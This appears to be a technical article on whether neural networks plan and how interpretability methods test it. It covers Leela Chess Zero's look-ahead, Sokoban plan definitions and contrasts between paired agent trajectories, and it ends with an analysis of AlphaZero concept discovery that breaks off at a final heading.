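# Interpreting multi-step planning through differences between paired agent trajectories

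## What is a plan inside a neural network, and how would one look for it?

A neural network turns an input, such as a chess position or a line of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers it computes at a layer for a given input are called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations represent, and some ask whether networks plan, meaning whether the activations behind a network's present action contain information about its later ones. One method, which few researchers have used so far, compares two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that start from the same state and take different actions at one decision. They hope to find a plan in the difference between the activations along the two trajectories. Judging whether this could work requires knowing what would count as a plan and what researchers can already find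 with a single input.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a chess puzzle. White's only winning move is to sacrifice a knight on g6, where a black pawn can take it. The knight gives check and the white queen covers the king's escape square, so Black must capture. The capture moves the pawn off the h-file, where it was shielding the black king, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. If each player's turn counts as one move, the sacrifice is the 1st move and the mate is the 3rd.

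Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program similar to DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network picks the knight move after a single pass through its layers. Jenner and colleagues ran the network without its usual search procedure. Even without search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Did the network work out the mate before choosing the sacrifice, or did it recognise a familiar pattern?

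The pattern explanation is more plausible than it first sounds. In the comments under Jenner's blog post of the same title, a reader explained how it could work for this position. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king stands on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. At first it would also play the move in positions where the combination fails, but with more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would need information about h4, a square that matters only on the third move, even though it never works through the moves in order. So if scrambling that information stops the network from playing the knight move, the experiment still doesn't show which explanation is right.

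Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a continuum. A network might learn the trick for exactly these squares, for the mirror image as well, for any rook mate along the h-file, or, at the far end, a procedure that works for almost any position. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in the middle. The reader proposed training a network both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but removing one tactical motif from the mate-prediction data only. A network that calculates should still predict those mates, because it can find the moves and inspect the final position. Jenner expected that for a narrow motif the prediction would carry over anyway, provided the two tasks shared most of the network, so the test might not cleanly distinguish the two explanations.

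### Policy, value and tree search

The network's outputs include a policy, which assigns a probability to every legal move, and a value, which estimates how well things will turn out from the position. Leela's value gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The full program feeds the policy and the value into Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which runs outside the network and explores possible continuations.

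As *Chess AI* describes AlphaZero's version, the search starts from a tree that holds only the current position. Each simulation walks down the tree, adds a new position at the end, evaluates that position with the network, and passes the result back up to update the estimate for every move on the path. At each step down, the search takes the action *a* that maximises

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

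Here Q(s,a) is the average value found so far after taking action *a* in state *s*, P(s,a) is the probability the policy gives *a*, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried *a* in *s*, and C is a weight. The sum runs over all the actions available in *s*. The search favors moves with a high policy probability early on, but the second term shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the average value gradually outweighs the policy's initial preferences. When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits. Each walk down the tree is a trajectory, or rollout, although the program doesn't play it on the board. The best sequence of moves for both players is called the principal variation.

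The network learns its policy from the results of such searches, so its first guess can reflect a great deal of earlier searching, whether or not the network does anything like a search when it makes that guess. The complete program considers later moves because programmers wrote code to do so. Whether the network alone also considers them is an open question, and evidence about the complete program does not answer it.

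### Heuristic, look-ahead, plan and search

A heuristic is a rule that picks an action from features of the present state without considering later ones. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, a network could learn to play a knight fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, just from how it looks on the board. Look-ahead means using information about possible later moves to choose the present one. If Leela's activations represent the rook's arrival on h4, and that representation raises the probability of the knight move, then Leela looks ahead in this position, even if the mechanism is narrow.

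For plans, the most exact definition comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, begin with a plan as nothing more than a sequence of future actions. Every agent that goes on acting has one of those, so the weight falls on their second definition, of a *causally represented* plan. Let z_t be the network's state now, s_k a hypothetical later state of the puzzle, and a_k the action the agent would take there. The network causally represents its plan if some simple model *m* meets two conditions:

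- Prediction: *m* recovers the later actions from the present state with sufficient accuracy, so that a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) on average for k > t.
- Causality: when an experimenter modifies z_t, the later actions change in the way that *m* predicts.

The model must be simple because one capable of playing Sokoban could work out a_k from s_k without using z_t. The causality condition also rules out such a model, because changing z_t would not change its predictions. The kind of plan worth looking for is thus an internal representation of later actions that affects what the agent does.

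Leela fits this definition awkwardly. The Sokoban network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one step to the next, so an edit made now can alter an action many steps later. In the experiments of Jenner and colleagues, Leela's network receives each position as a fresh input, so its representation of the 3rd move can only influence its choice of the 1st. Editing its activations before the sacrifice can change whether it plays the sacrifice, but the network computes the rook move anew after the pawn takes.

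Search is a stronger notion than look-ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues define it as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. Jenner's post describes how a network could look ahead without searching. It might follow one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, fall back on some safe move by rule of thumb, without comparing lines. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares lines, though Jenner strongly suspected that it sometimes does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later examined alternative lines in the same family of networks.

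*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This is stricter than requiring a causally represented plan, which the agent may never have evaluated. The paper also notes that classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, while reinforcement learning usually reserves the term for agents that use an explicit model of their environment. Because definitions vary, two papers with the same measurements can disagree about whether a network plans.

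### What each tool can prove

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, such as which way a box will move next. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A flexible enough probe may even compute the answer itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this problem with Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello without ever seeing a board. Nonlinear probes recovered the whole board from its activations, which left open whether the network or the probe had worked it out. Later research recovered the board with linear probes, which can do little more than take a weighted sum, by labeling squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Baselines also help show how much of a probe's success depends on what the network has learned.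 Bush and colleagues trained matching probes on the raw puzzle, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of Leela with random weights.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in particular activations. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and lets the second run continue. If the output changes, the replaced activations carried information that differed between the inputs and that the network needed. Jenner and colleagues paired each puzzle with a "corrupted" copy that had one small alteration, such as an extra or missing piece. They had also tried patching in activations from a random position in their dataset, but many parts of the network then seemed important, so this did little to narrow the search. To find useful alterations, they generated many small ones at random and kept those that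 disrupted Leela's choice of move but barely affected a weaker network, reasoning that shallow heuristics would mostly ignore such changes. Each pair consists of two versions of one position, rather than two trajectories that diverge because of a decision by the agent.

Probing and patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had language models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, probes at the break between the two lines could predict the coming rhyme. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line, so they did not use the rhyme information that the probes had found at the line break.

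Chess studies often report the effect of a patch in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a move with probability p. In the layer that Jenner and colleagues single out, patching the square where the 3rd move lands lowered the log odds of Leela's correct move by 1.88 on average. If the move started at 50%, or log odds of 0, that drop would leave odds of e^(−1.88), about 0.15, and a probability of 0.15/1.15, or about 13%. The same drop from 99% would leave about 94%, so converting a change in log odds into a change in probability requires knowing the starting probability.

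Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. A drop in performance suggests that the component mattered, but the zeros may also have given later layers inputs unlike those in training. As precautions in their Sokoban experiments, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, zeroed only what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute the rest from the current puzzle. They also compared the effects of ablating equal numbers of suspected plan channels and other channels.

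With steering, the experimenter pushes activations in a chosen direction and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues took the direction from a linear probe. Where *p* is the probe's weight vector and *h* the activation, they replaced *h* with

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output, h·p, to a target α, and it leaves *h* unchanged if the output is already at least α. If the box then goes where the edited output indicates, the probe meets the causality condition for that action. If α is too high, the agent moves at random, so a change in behaviour alone is weak evidence that the probe meets this condition.

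These methods mostly require a researcher to know what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder requires less prior knowledge. It is a network that rewrites an activation *h* as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary and rebuilds an approximation ĥ from them. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where *f* lists the strengths of the features and λ sets how heavily to penalise using many of them. A researcher then names each feature, for example "rook threat", after looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. The method shows that a feature helps to reconstruct the activations, but its name and any role in the network's decision remain guesses. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, split Leela into features with related techniques, which imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations.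 They checked some of the names against explicit chess rules, and measured a feature's role by subtracting it and recording how the probability of a given move changed.

### Is one hidden state enough?

Many of these experiments read the network at one moment. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, for instance, reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from a network trained without human games, but these concepts concern single positions. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) argues that methods based on a single hidden state (the activations at one moment) are "unable to interpret multi-step reasoning, e.g. planning". Poupart instead proposes a sparse autoencoder for pairs of trajectories, one optimal and one suboptimal. It builds on a distinction that Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) draw in *Bridging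 the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* between static concepts, which one position can show, and dynamic concepts, which require a sequence.

In the knight puzzle, a single set of activations has to encode the material, the safety of both kings, the attacked squares and much else, all mixed together, and nothing marks which part concerns the future. If we follow the game after the sacrifice and again after a quieter move, then subtract one set of activations from the other, much of what the two lines share should cancel.

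As a general statement, though, the claim conflicts with the definition of a causally represented plan, which is a property of the single state z_t, and both Sokoban teams report reading future moves from such a state. Subtraction can also remove the plan itself. At the branch point, where the two trajectories take different actions, they still share the same position and history, so a deterministic network computes identical activations for both and the difference is zero. If the network has a plan when it chooses the sacrifice, that plan may already be in the shared activations that cancel out. (Poupart's design keeps the starting activations as an input, but it tries to assign whatever depends on them to a separate set of features.) One step later the difference is no longer zero, but the network is then processing two different boards, one with a knight on g6 and one without, so its activations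 would differ even if it had never planned anything.

Poupart's claim is therefore a hypothesis to test. Finding one plan that meets both the prediction and the causality conditions in a single hidden state would refute it as worded, but not a weaker version of it. Researchers have to choose what a probe predicts, so a second trajectory might help them find plans whose form they had not guessed.

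## How are paired trajectories built, and what does their difference measure?

Call the shared starting state s_0, or the root. The agent prefers the action a⁺ there and rejects a⁻, and one trajectory follows each. After *t* moves the two lines have reached the states s_t⁺ and s_t⁻. If h(s) is the activation at some fixed layer when the network processes state *s*, the activation difference at depth *t* is

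δ_t = h(s_t⁺) − h(s_t⁻)

In the knight puzzle, s_0 is the position before the sacrifice and a⁺ is the sacrifice. At s_2⁺ the pawn has captured on g6 and the rook is one move from mate. If a⁻ is a quiet king move, s_2⁻ is the position after that move and Black's reply. White is to move in both s_2⁺ and s_2⁻. Leela's input flips the board when it is Black's turn, so two similar boards can produce quite different inputs, as Poupart notes. Comparing states at equal depth avoids this.

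Leela's input also contains the seven boards before the current one, so at depth 2 the two inputs share six of their eight boards, including the root. They stop sharing boards at depth 8.

### Where the second trajectory comes from

A search tree already contains many lines that start from the same root position. Schut and colleagues took their pairs from AlphaZero's search tree, matching the line the search chose with lines that had lower values or fewer visits. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" therefore reflect whatever the search found by evaluating later positions.

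Poupart did without the tree and scored moves from the network's raw output:

U(s,a) = α·V(s+a) + β·M(s+a) + γ·P(s,a)

Here s+a is the position after the move, V and P come from the network's value and policy, M is a term based on the network's estimate of how long the game will last, and α, β and γ are weights. For a suboptimal line, Poupart sampled from the moves that remained after removing the optimal ones, so the two lines can differ in many moves, not just the first. The label "optimal" is also less reliable here than in a search tree. In test matches against the policy alone, the best version of the formula was about even and most versions clearly lost.

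A researcher can run a language-model agent on the same task several times and pair a successful run with a failed one. *Neural Procedural Memory* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the activations at the last token of each whole trajectory, by which point the runs may have differed for many steps. This is convenient because nobody has to identify the branch point, but it makes the difference harder to interpret. *RoboIRS* (2026) estimates the branch point for robots after the runs are finished. It labels a failed run as failing from the first step at which the robot's end-effector, the part that handles objects, leaves the region that successful runs passed through, although the decision that caused the failure may have come earlier.

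In *REVEAL*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) match individual events across a successful and a failed run, preferring events that involve the same kind of tool and come after a similar amount of text. GPT-5.6-sol, a large model, produced the runs, but the activations come from smaller open models that process the recorded text. Any difference they find is therefore in the smaller models' activations, not in those of the agent that made the decisions.

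Forcing an action gives more control. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, make a simulated driver take its second-best action once and then let it follow its own policy. F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, step through a trajectory and forbid the original action at each state in turn. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) applies the idea to language models by forcing each of the two most likely next tokens, sampling 64 continuations of each, and measuring the distance between their hidden states at every layer. Both sets of continuations use the same random numbers, so that random sampling adds less to the difference. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) restarts an agent from an error and similarly gives both branches the same number of remaining steps and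 the same generation limits.

Forcing a single action can change a trajectory too little or too much. When Amitai and colleagues forced actions in states where the driving agent's estimates for its actions differed most, the agent tended to return to its original path, and the two trajectories looked almost identical. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) removed the chosen action from the options of a language model browsing live websites, then ran it again. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the word overlap between their pages had fallen to 0.52, where 1 means identical. If the paths rejoin, δ_t shrinks towards zero even if the agent had a plan at the root. If they separate this fast, δ_t may mostly reflect differences between the two web pages.

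Researchers can also keep the route and change the surroundings. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) replays the same simulated movements with another background video, and then with a recoloured agent as well. The new background changed the representation in an existing model, LAOM, by up to 38%, compared with 3% to 6% in the paper's own model. These replays are a useful control because they measure how large a difference can get when the agent does exactly the same thing. They are not paired trajectories in the sense used here, since no decision differs.

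### Showing people the road not taken

Some researchers compare such trajectories without looking inside the agent. They work in explainable reinforcement learning, which aims to make agents' behaviour understandable to users. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that compare an agent's sequence of states and actions with a counterfactual one, using rewards, actions or types of risk.

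Amitai and colleagues turned their driving pairs into short videos. A red rectangle starts at the agent's car and moves away from it, showing where the second-best action would have led over 7 steps. For their main studies, they picked the moments with the largest |V(s_7⁺) − V(s_7⁻)|, the gap between the agent's value estimates for the two end states. Viewers then judged which of two rewards, such as high speed or changing lanes, mattered more to the agent.

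In a study with 115 participants, those who saw the videos got 42% of these comparisons right. A second group saw bar charts of how much of each reward the agent expected, and got 45%. Those who saw both got 64%, and a smaller study found a similar pattern. The videos show only what happens, so the result suggests that outcomes alone leave much of an agent's motivation unexplained. But participants didn't enjoy the combination, and just over half of those in the smaller study ranked it last.

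Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, use "counterfactual trajectories" differently. They steer an agent into an unfamiliar part of a four-room grid and show users what it does from there, with no second trajectory from the same starting point. Users who saw these videos picked the agent's real behaviour out of three videos 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Users who had seen ordinary samples of its behaviour did so only 4% of the time, apparently because those samples misled them. When users predicted whether the agent would succeed, the choice of videos made no significant difference.

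F and colleagues use alternative paths to test how good a path is. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum, every deviation from the path their method ranked best took longer. This is evidence that the path was good, but an agent with a very good heuristic and no plan could also have produced it.

### Editing the position instead

Activation patching usually uses a different kind of pair. The simplest is two sentences that differ in one word, such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". Jenner and colleagues' altered chess puzzles follow the same principle. The experimenter compares the root s_0 with an edited root s_0′, measuring both before the agent acts. The difference h(s_0) − h(s_0′) can therefore include information about later moves that the network uses to choose its current one.

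*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) shows how an edit can isolate one variable's effect on behaviour. The network looks for cheese in a maze, and 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer appear to track where the cheese is. When the researchers replaced those channels' activations with ones from a different maze, the network's behaviour changed if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, but not if it was in the same place. The walls differed in both cases, so the channels' effect on behaviour depends on the position of the cheese. The experiment doesn't test whether the network also represents a route to the cheese.

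Patching between two trajectories is harder. Aghzal and colleagues point out that an agent's context grows with every action while its surroundings change, so no two steps share a comparable baseline. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) avoids this problem by patching between two versions of the same agent history at matched positions. It is therefore an edited-input study, even though the input records several actions.

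### Why the root cancels

Poupart, following Schut and colleagues, joins the root's activation to the later one:

h⁺ = [h(s_0); h(s_t⁺)]

h⁻ = [h(s_0); h(s_t⁻)]

The semicolon means that one list of numbers follows the other. This seems to keep the root in the comparison, but for a linear score it makes no difference. Such a score multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If we split the weights in the same way, w = [w_0; w_t], then

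w·h⁺ = w_0·h(s_0) + w_t·h(s_t⁺)

w·h⁻ = w_0·h(s_0) + w_t·h(s_t⁻)

and therefore

w·h⁺ − w·h⁻ = w_t·(h(s_t⁺) − h(s_t⁻)) = w_t·δ_t

Whatever the network represented at s_0, including any plan, adds the same amount to both scores. This holds for every choice of weights, no matter how complicated the network that computed the activations is.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the second measures how strongly the network represents a mate on the h-file. One network already represents the mate at the root, with h(s_0) = (4, 6), and another does not, with h(s_0) = (4, 0). Later in the game, both have h(s_t⁺) = (2, 5) and h(s_t⁻) = (2, 1). Let w_0 = (1, 2) and w_t = (1, 0.5).

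- With foresight, the root adds 16, so the scores are 16 + 4.5 = 20.5 and 16 + 2.5 = 18.5.
- Without foresight, the root adds 4, so the scores are 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 and 4 + 2.5 = 6.5.

The difference is 2 for both networks.

Including the shared root can raise a probe's accuracy without helping it tell the preferred line from the rejected one, because a classifier compares each score with a fixed threshold and not with the other member of the pair. Suppose the later activations give the preferred and rejected lines scores of 5 and 3 from one root, and 1 and −1 from another. No single threshold separates both preferred lines from both rejected ones. If the root part subtracts 4 from each score in the first pair and nothing in the second, both pairs score 1 and −1, and a threshold of 0 classifies all four lines correctly. The root has only corrected for where each pair started, and the gap within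 each pair is still 2.

A linear contrast shows what the network detects after the moves have been made, not what it predicted beforehand. At s_2⁺ in the knight puzzle, checkmate is one move away, and a network that detects such threats by pattern matching might represent the mate there without having predicted it at s_0.

*PhyLatent* (2026) describes a case where a system recognized the better of two outcomes but failed to predict it. The system is a world model, a network that predicts how actions will change a scene, and it scores plans by a cost that should be lower when the result is closer to the goal. For two plans from the same simulator state, it predicted costs of 2.87 for the original and 55.00 for an alternative. When it encoded the scenes that the plans actually led to, the costs were 227.16 and 81.32, which favored the alternative. The alternative reached the goal, and the original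 didn't within its allotted steps. Comparing only the later activations would have shown that the network could tell the better outcome from the worse one, but not that it had ranked them wrongly beforehand.

A model with memory, such as a recurrent network or a language model that can draw on its earlier activations, may carry a plan from the root into s_t⁺ and s_t⁻. Anything it carries unchanged into both still cancels, but δ_t could show that the model abandoned the plan on one trajectory and kept it on the other.

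The steering method of Du and colleagues can remove even a plan that differs between the two runs. Let B be the activation just before the agent responds and R the average of the activations at the start and end of its response. They compute R − B for each event and then subtract the failed run's result from the successful run's:

(R⁺ − B⁺) − (R⁻ − B⁻) = (R⁺ − R⁻) − (B⁺ − B⁻)

If the two runs already had different plans before responding, and those plans stayed the same during the response, the result does not capture that difference. This is not a problem for improving an agent, which was their aim, but it makes the result poorly suited to finding plans.

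### What a nonlinear encoder could add

Poupart's sparse autoencoder is not a linear score. Each of its features has the form

f = ReLU(u·h(s_0) + v·h(s_t) + b)

where u and v are weights, b is a constant and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Write r for the root's contribution, u·h(s_0) + b, and suppose that v·h(s_t) is 3 on the preferred line and 1 on the rejected one. If r = 0, the feature takes the values 3 and 1, a difference of 2. If r = −2, the values are 1 and 0 and the difference is 1. If r = −4, both are zero and the difference vanishes. The root now works like a gate that determines how much of the later difference gets through.

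That allows a feature to reflect a plan. It might respond only when the root's activations represented a rook move to h4 and the rook can now make that move. But another feature might respond when the black king stood on h8 at the root and the rook can now reach h4. This second feature involves no foresight, yet it could respond in many of the same games. To tell the two apart, a researcher would still have to find out what in h(s_0) opens the gate.

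### Testing for foresight at the root

A direct test has to measure h(s_0) before either action. Since both trajectories share that activation, the contrast must come from elsewhere, either from many different roots or from edited versions of one. A researcher could train a probe on h(s_0) to predict where the 3rd move of the preferred line will land, and check that it beats the same probe trained on the raw board. The next step would be to change that information in h(s_0) and see whether

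log P(a⁺ | s_0) − log P(a⁻ | s_0)

changes as predicted. In the knight puzzle, weakening the representation of the rook's arrival on h4 should make the sacrifice less likely relative to the quiet move, and equally large changes in other directions should not.

Paired trajectories could still suggest where to look for a plan. The weights w_t that separate s_t⁺ from s_t⁻ define a direction, and one could test whether the same direction in h(s_0) predicts and controls the choice. If it doesn't, the network may still have a plan, since it may represent a mate three moves away quite differently from one already on the board.

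Aghzal and colleagues tried something close to this on their web agent, which often tried to use page elements that did not exist. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80, meaning it would rank a random error above a random valid action 80% of the time. Steering with the weights of a probe from a later point, when the agent was about to name the page element, corrected up to 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. The early prediction and the successful intervention therefore concern different moments. The probes also predicted errors in the agent's next action, not in actions several steps away.

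## What separates the lines AlphaZero chose from the lines it rejected?

Poupart took the idea of dynamic concepts from a project by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, who wanted to find chess ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and to teach them to some of the world's best players. The project was published as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). Its preprint, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), gives more of the settings and tests.

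They call a plan "a deliberate sequence of actions optimizing for one or more relevant concepts", and a concept a unit of knowledge that a vector in the network's activation space can represent. This differs from a causally represented plan because it concerns why a line is good, and leaves open whether the network represented the later moves when it chose the first one. If AlphaZero prefers one line to another, they expect the preferred line to contain more of some concept, and some direction in the activations to measure it.

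### From a search tree to a vector

The method runs AlphaZero's tree search from a position s_0 and takes two lines from the resulting tree. One is the chosen line, s_1⁺ to s_T⁺, in which each player makes the move with the best value estimate. The other is a rejected line. The method then feeds every position on both lines to the network and records the activations at one layer. Most of the work uses layer 19, the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value outputs, where an activation consists of 16,384 numbers (256 for each of the 64 squares).

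Next they look for a vector *v* that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·h(s_t⁺) ≥ v·h(s_t⁻) for every t ≤ T

The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *v*. The method keeps it small to push most entries to zero, on the idea that a unit of knowledge should contain nothing superfluous. The condition on the activation difference is v·δ_t ≥ 0 at every depth. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck at a local one.

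A very large number of directions satisfy the constraint from a single pair of lines. The researchers therefore add rejected lines that branch off after the chosen line's 1st move, its 2nd move and so on, and require the chosen line to score at least as high as each of them. This should reduce noise and make it less likely that *v* mixes several unrelated ideas. The last branch starts about five moves before the end, so that no rejected line is very short. In the preprint, the lines are 5 or 10 moves long. If a concept matters only to the player making the plan, the constraints apply only at every second position.

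The method discards pairs of lines with nearly the same value and number of visits, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary. The preprint uses a value gap of 0.20.

### Plans that prevent something

Chess players often make a move to stop something from happening. If the chosen line avoids the loss of a piece, then a vector that measures the loss of a piece should score lower on it, and the researchers reverse the inequality:

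v·h(s_t⁺) ≤ v·h(s_t⁻)

A chosen line can increase something, such as the activity of the pieces (active planning), or avoid something, such as passivity (prophylactic planning). The distinction makes sense on a chessboard, but the optimisation cannot detect it. If *v* satisfies the original constraints, −*v* satisfies the reversed ones and has the same norm, so the two versions of the problem have the same solutions with the signs flipped. Somebody therefore has to look at the positions to decide whether a line gained activity or avoided passivity, because the activations alone don't show which.

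### The zero vector

As printed, the problem has a trivial solution in which every entry of *v* is zero. Each constraint then becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is satisfied, and the norm is zero, smaller than that of any other vector. The preprint's appendix lists the standard package cvxpy as the solver but gives no condition that would exclude this solution.

The usual remedy is a margin, such as v·δ_t ≥ 1. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the differences at two depths are δ_1 = (2, 1) and δ_2 = (1, −0.5). Then *v* must satisfy 2v_1 + v_2 ≥ 1 and v_1 − 0.5v_2 ≥ 1, and the solution with the smallest L1 norm is v = (1, 0). The second number, which is higher in the chosen line at one depth and in the rejected line at the other, gets no weight. If the right-hand side were 0 instead of 1, the solution would be (0, 0). A margin could apply only after the lines diverge, because before that δ_t is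 zero and no vector can produce a positive score.

The code must have contained something like this, because the zero vector would have passed the researchers' validation perfectly, and their vectors did not.

### Does the method find concepts people already know?

The researchers validated the optimisation on labelled concepts that a single position can show. They fitted *v* on part of the data, requiring positions with the concept to score at least as high as positions without it, and counted how often this ordering held on the rest. At layer 19, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* reports about 99% for concepts concerning the pieces on the board and about 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish. An arbitrary direction would order about half of the pairs correctly, so 76% is moderately better than chance.

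*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that AlphaZero's activations contain many human concepts. The validation shows that this particular optimisation can recover some of them. It provides much less evidence about dynamic concepts, which the method is meant to find. There are no labels to check those against, because nobody has a list of AlphaZero's reasons for preferring one line to another.

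The preprint also tests steering along the concept vectors. If steering along a vector changed the network's play, that would show that the network uses the vector to choose its current move, but not that the vector represents a plan.

### Which vectors survive the filters

The researchers expected many of their vectors to represent familiar ideas or to fit only one position, so they first restricted the positions. They took two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker (the preprint gives 0.68). They then went through AlphaZero's games and kept the positions where the two networks' policies disagreed about the best move. These positions should involve things that AlphaZero learned late in training.

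The next filter asks whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers search a set of positions for "prototypes", positions where *v* again scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every depth. As a student they take an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one whose preferred move matches the teacher's on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They train it on some of the prototypes by minimising

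Σ_a π_t(a) · log(π_t(a) / π_s(a))

where π_t(a) and π_s(a) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to move *a*. The sum is zero when the two policies agree exactly. Finally they count how often the student picks the teacher's top move on prototypes it has not seen.

The student improved faster on these unseen prototypes than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play. The student also improved more than the copy when both were tested on random positions. So part of the benefit may come from prototypes being good teaching material in general, rather than from the concept they share.

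This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. Both versions of the paper give that figure when describing the rule for choosing the student, so it may include vectors for which no earlier network performed poorly enough to serve as the student, as well as vectors whose prototypes failed to teach the student.

Prototypes picked by a random vector would have been a more informative comparison than random positions. If the scores at different depths were independent, an arbitrary vector would pass all five tests on a five-move line in 1 in 32 positions. Neighbouring positions resemble each other, so the true rate is probably higher, and an arbitrary vector would also have many prototypes. Schut and colleagues remark in passing that a random vector would lead to no improvement, but the baseline they describe uses random positions.

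The last filter concerns novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with 17,184 positions from human games, and extracted from each set a list of basis vectors, ordered by how much of the variation they capture. They then tried to rebuild *v* from the first *k* vectors of each list. The novelty score is the error left by the human list minus the error left by AlphaZero's:

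min_β ‖v − Σ_{i≤k} β_i·u_i^human‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ_{i≤k} γ_i·u_i^AZ‖²

A vector passes if the score is positive for every *k* tested. Of the vectors that passed the teachability filter, 27.1% failed this test. At these rates, about 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teachability filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both.

At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for the human games, although at the input the human games span slightly more (730 against 728). Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the novelty score compares the positions that occur in the two kinds of games, as AlphaZero represents them. It doesn't measure what human players know. A vector fitted to AlphaZero's games may also be easier to reconstruct from those games than from human games, whatever it represents, and the test counts it as novel however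 small that advantage is.

### A queen retreats from the attack

In a prototype of one surviving concept, White seems close to a direct win. White's queen and rooks are on the kingside, the half of the board where kings usually shelter, and the black king on f8 is poorly protected. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5) to break through. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, withdrawing the queen to White's back rank to regroup the pieces on the other side of the board.

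The move gives up pressure on the king, and the regrouping is slow enough for Black to prepare against it. But according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

Here, *v* must score the positions after Qc1 at least as high as those on the rejected line at each depth. If the rejected line begins with Rxh5, the boards differ in where the queen and rook stand and whether there is still a black piece or pawn on h5, and a vector could satisfy the constraints by measuring any of these. It could also measure how well White stands, since the search chose the line partly for its value. The other prototypes make the narrowest of these readings less likely, because a vector that only detected a queen on c1 would fail in most of them. They don't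 rule out a broad reading, such as White's overall prospects.

The researchers also fitted a graph relating the new vectors to labelled ones, with links that reflect how strongly and how often two concepts go together. One discovered concept had positive links to White's space (roughly, how much of the board White controls) and to recapturing material. These links give some idea of the concept's content, but a static evaluation can detect both space and recaptures once the pieces have moved.

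### Can grandmasters learn the concepts?

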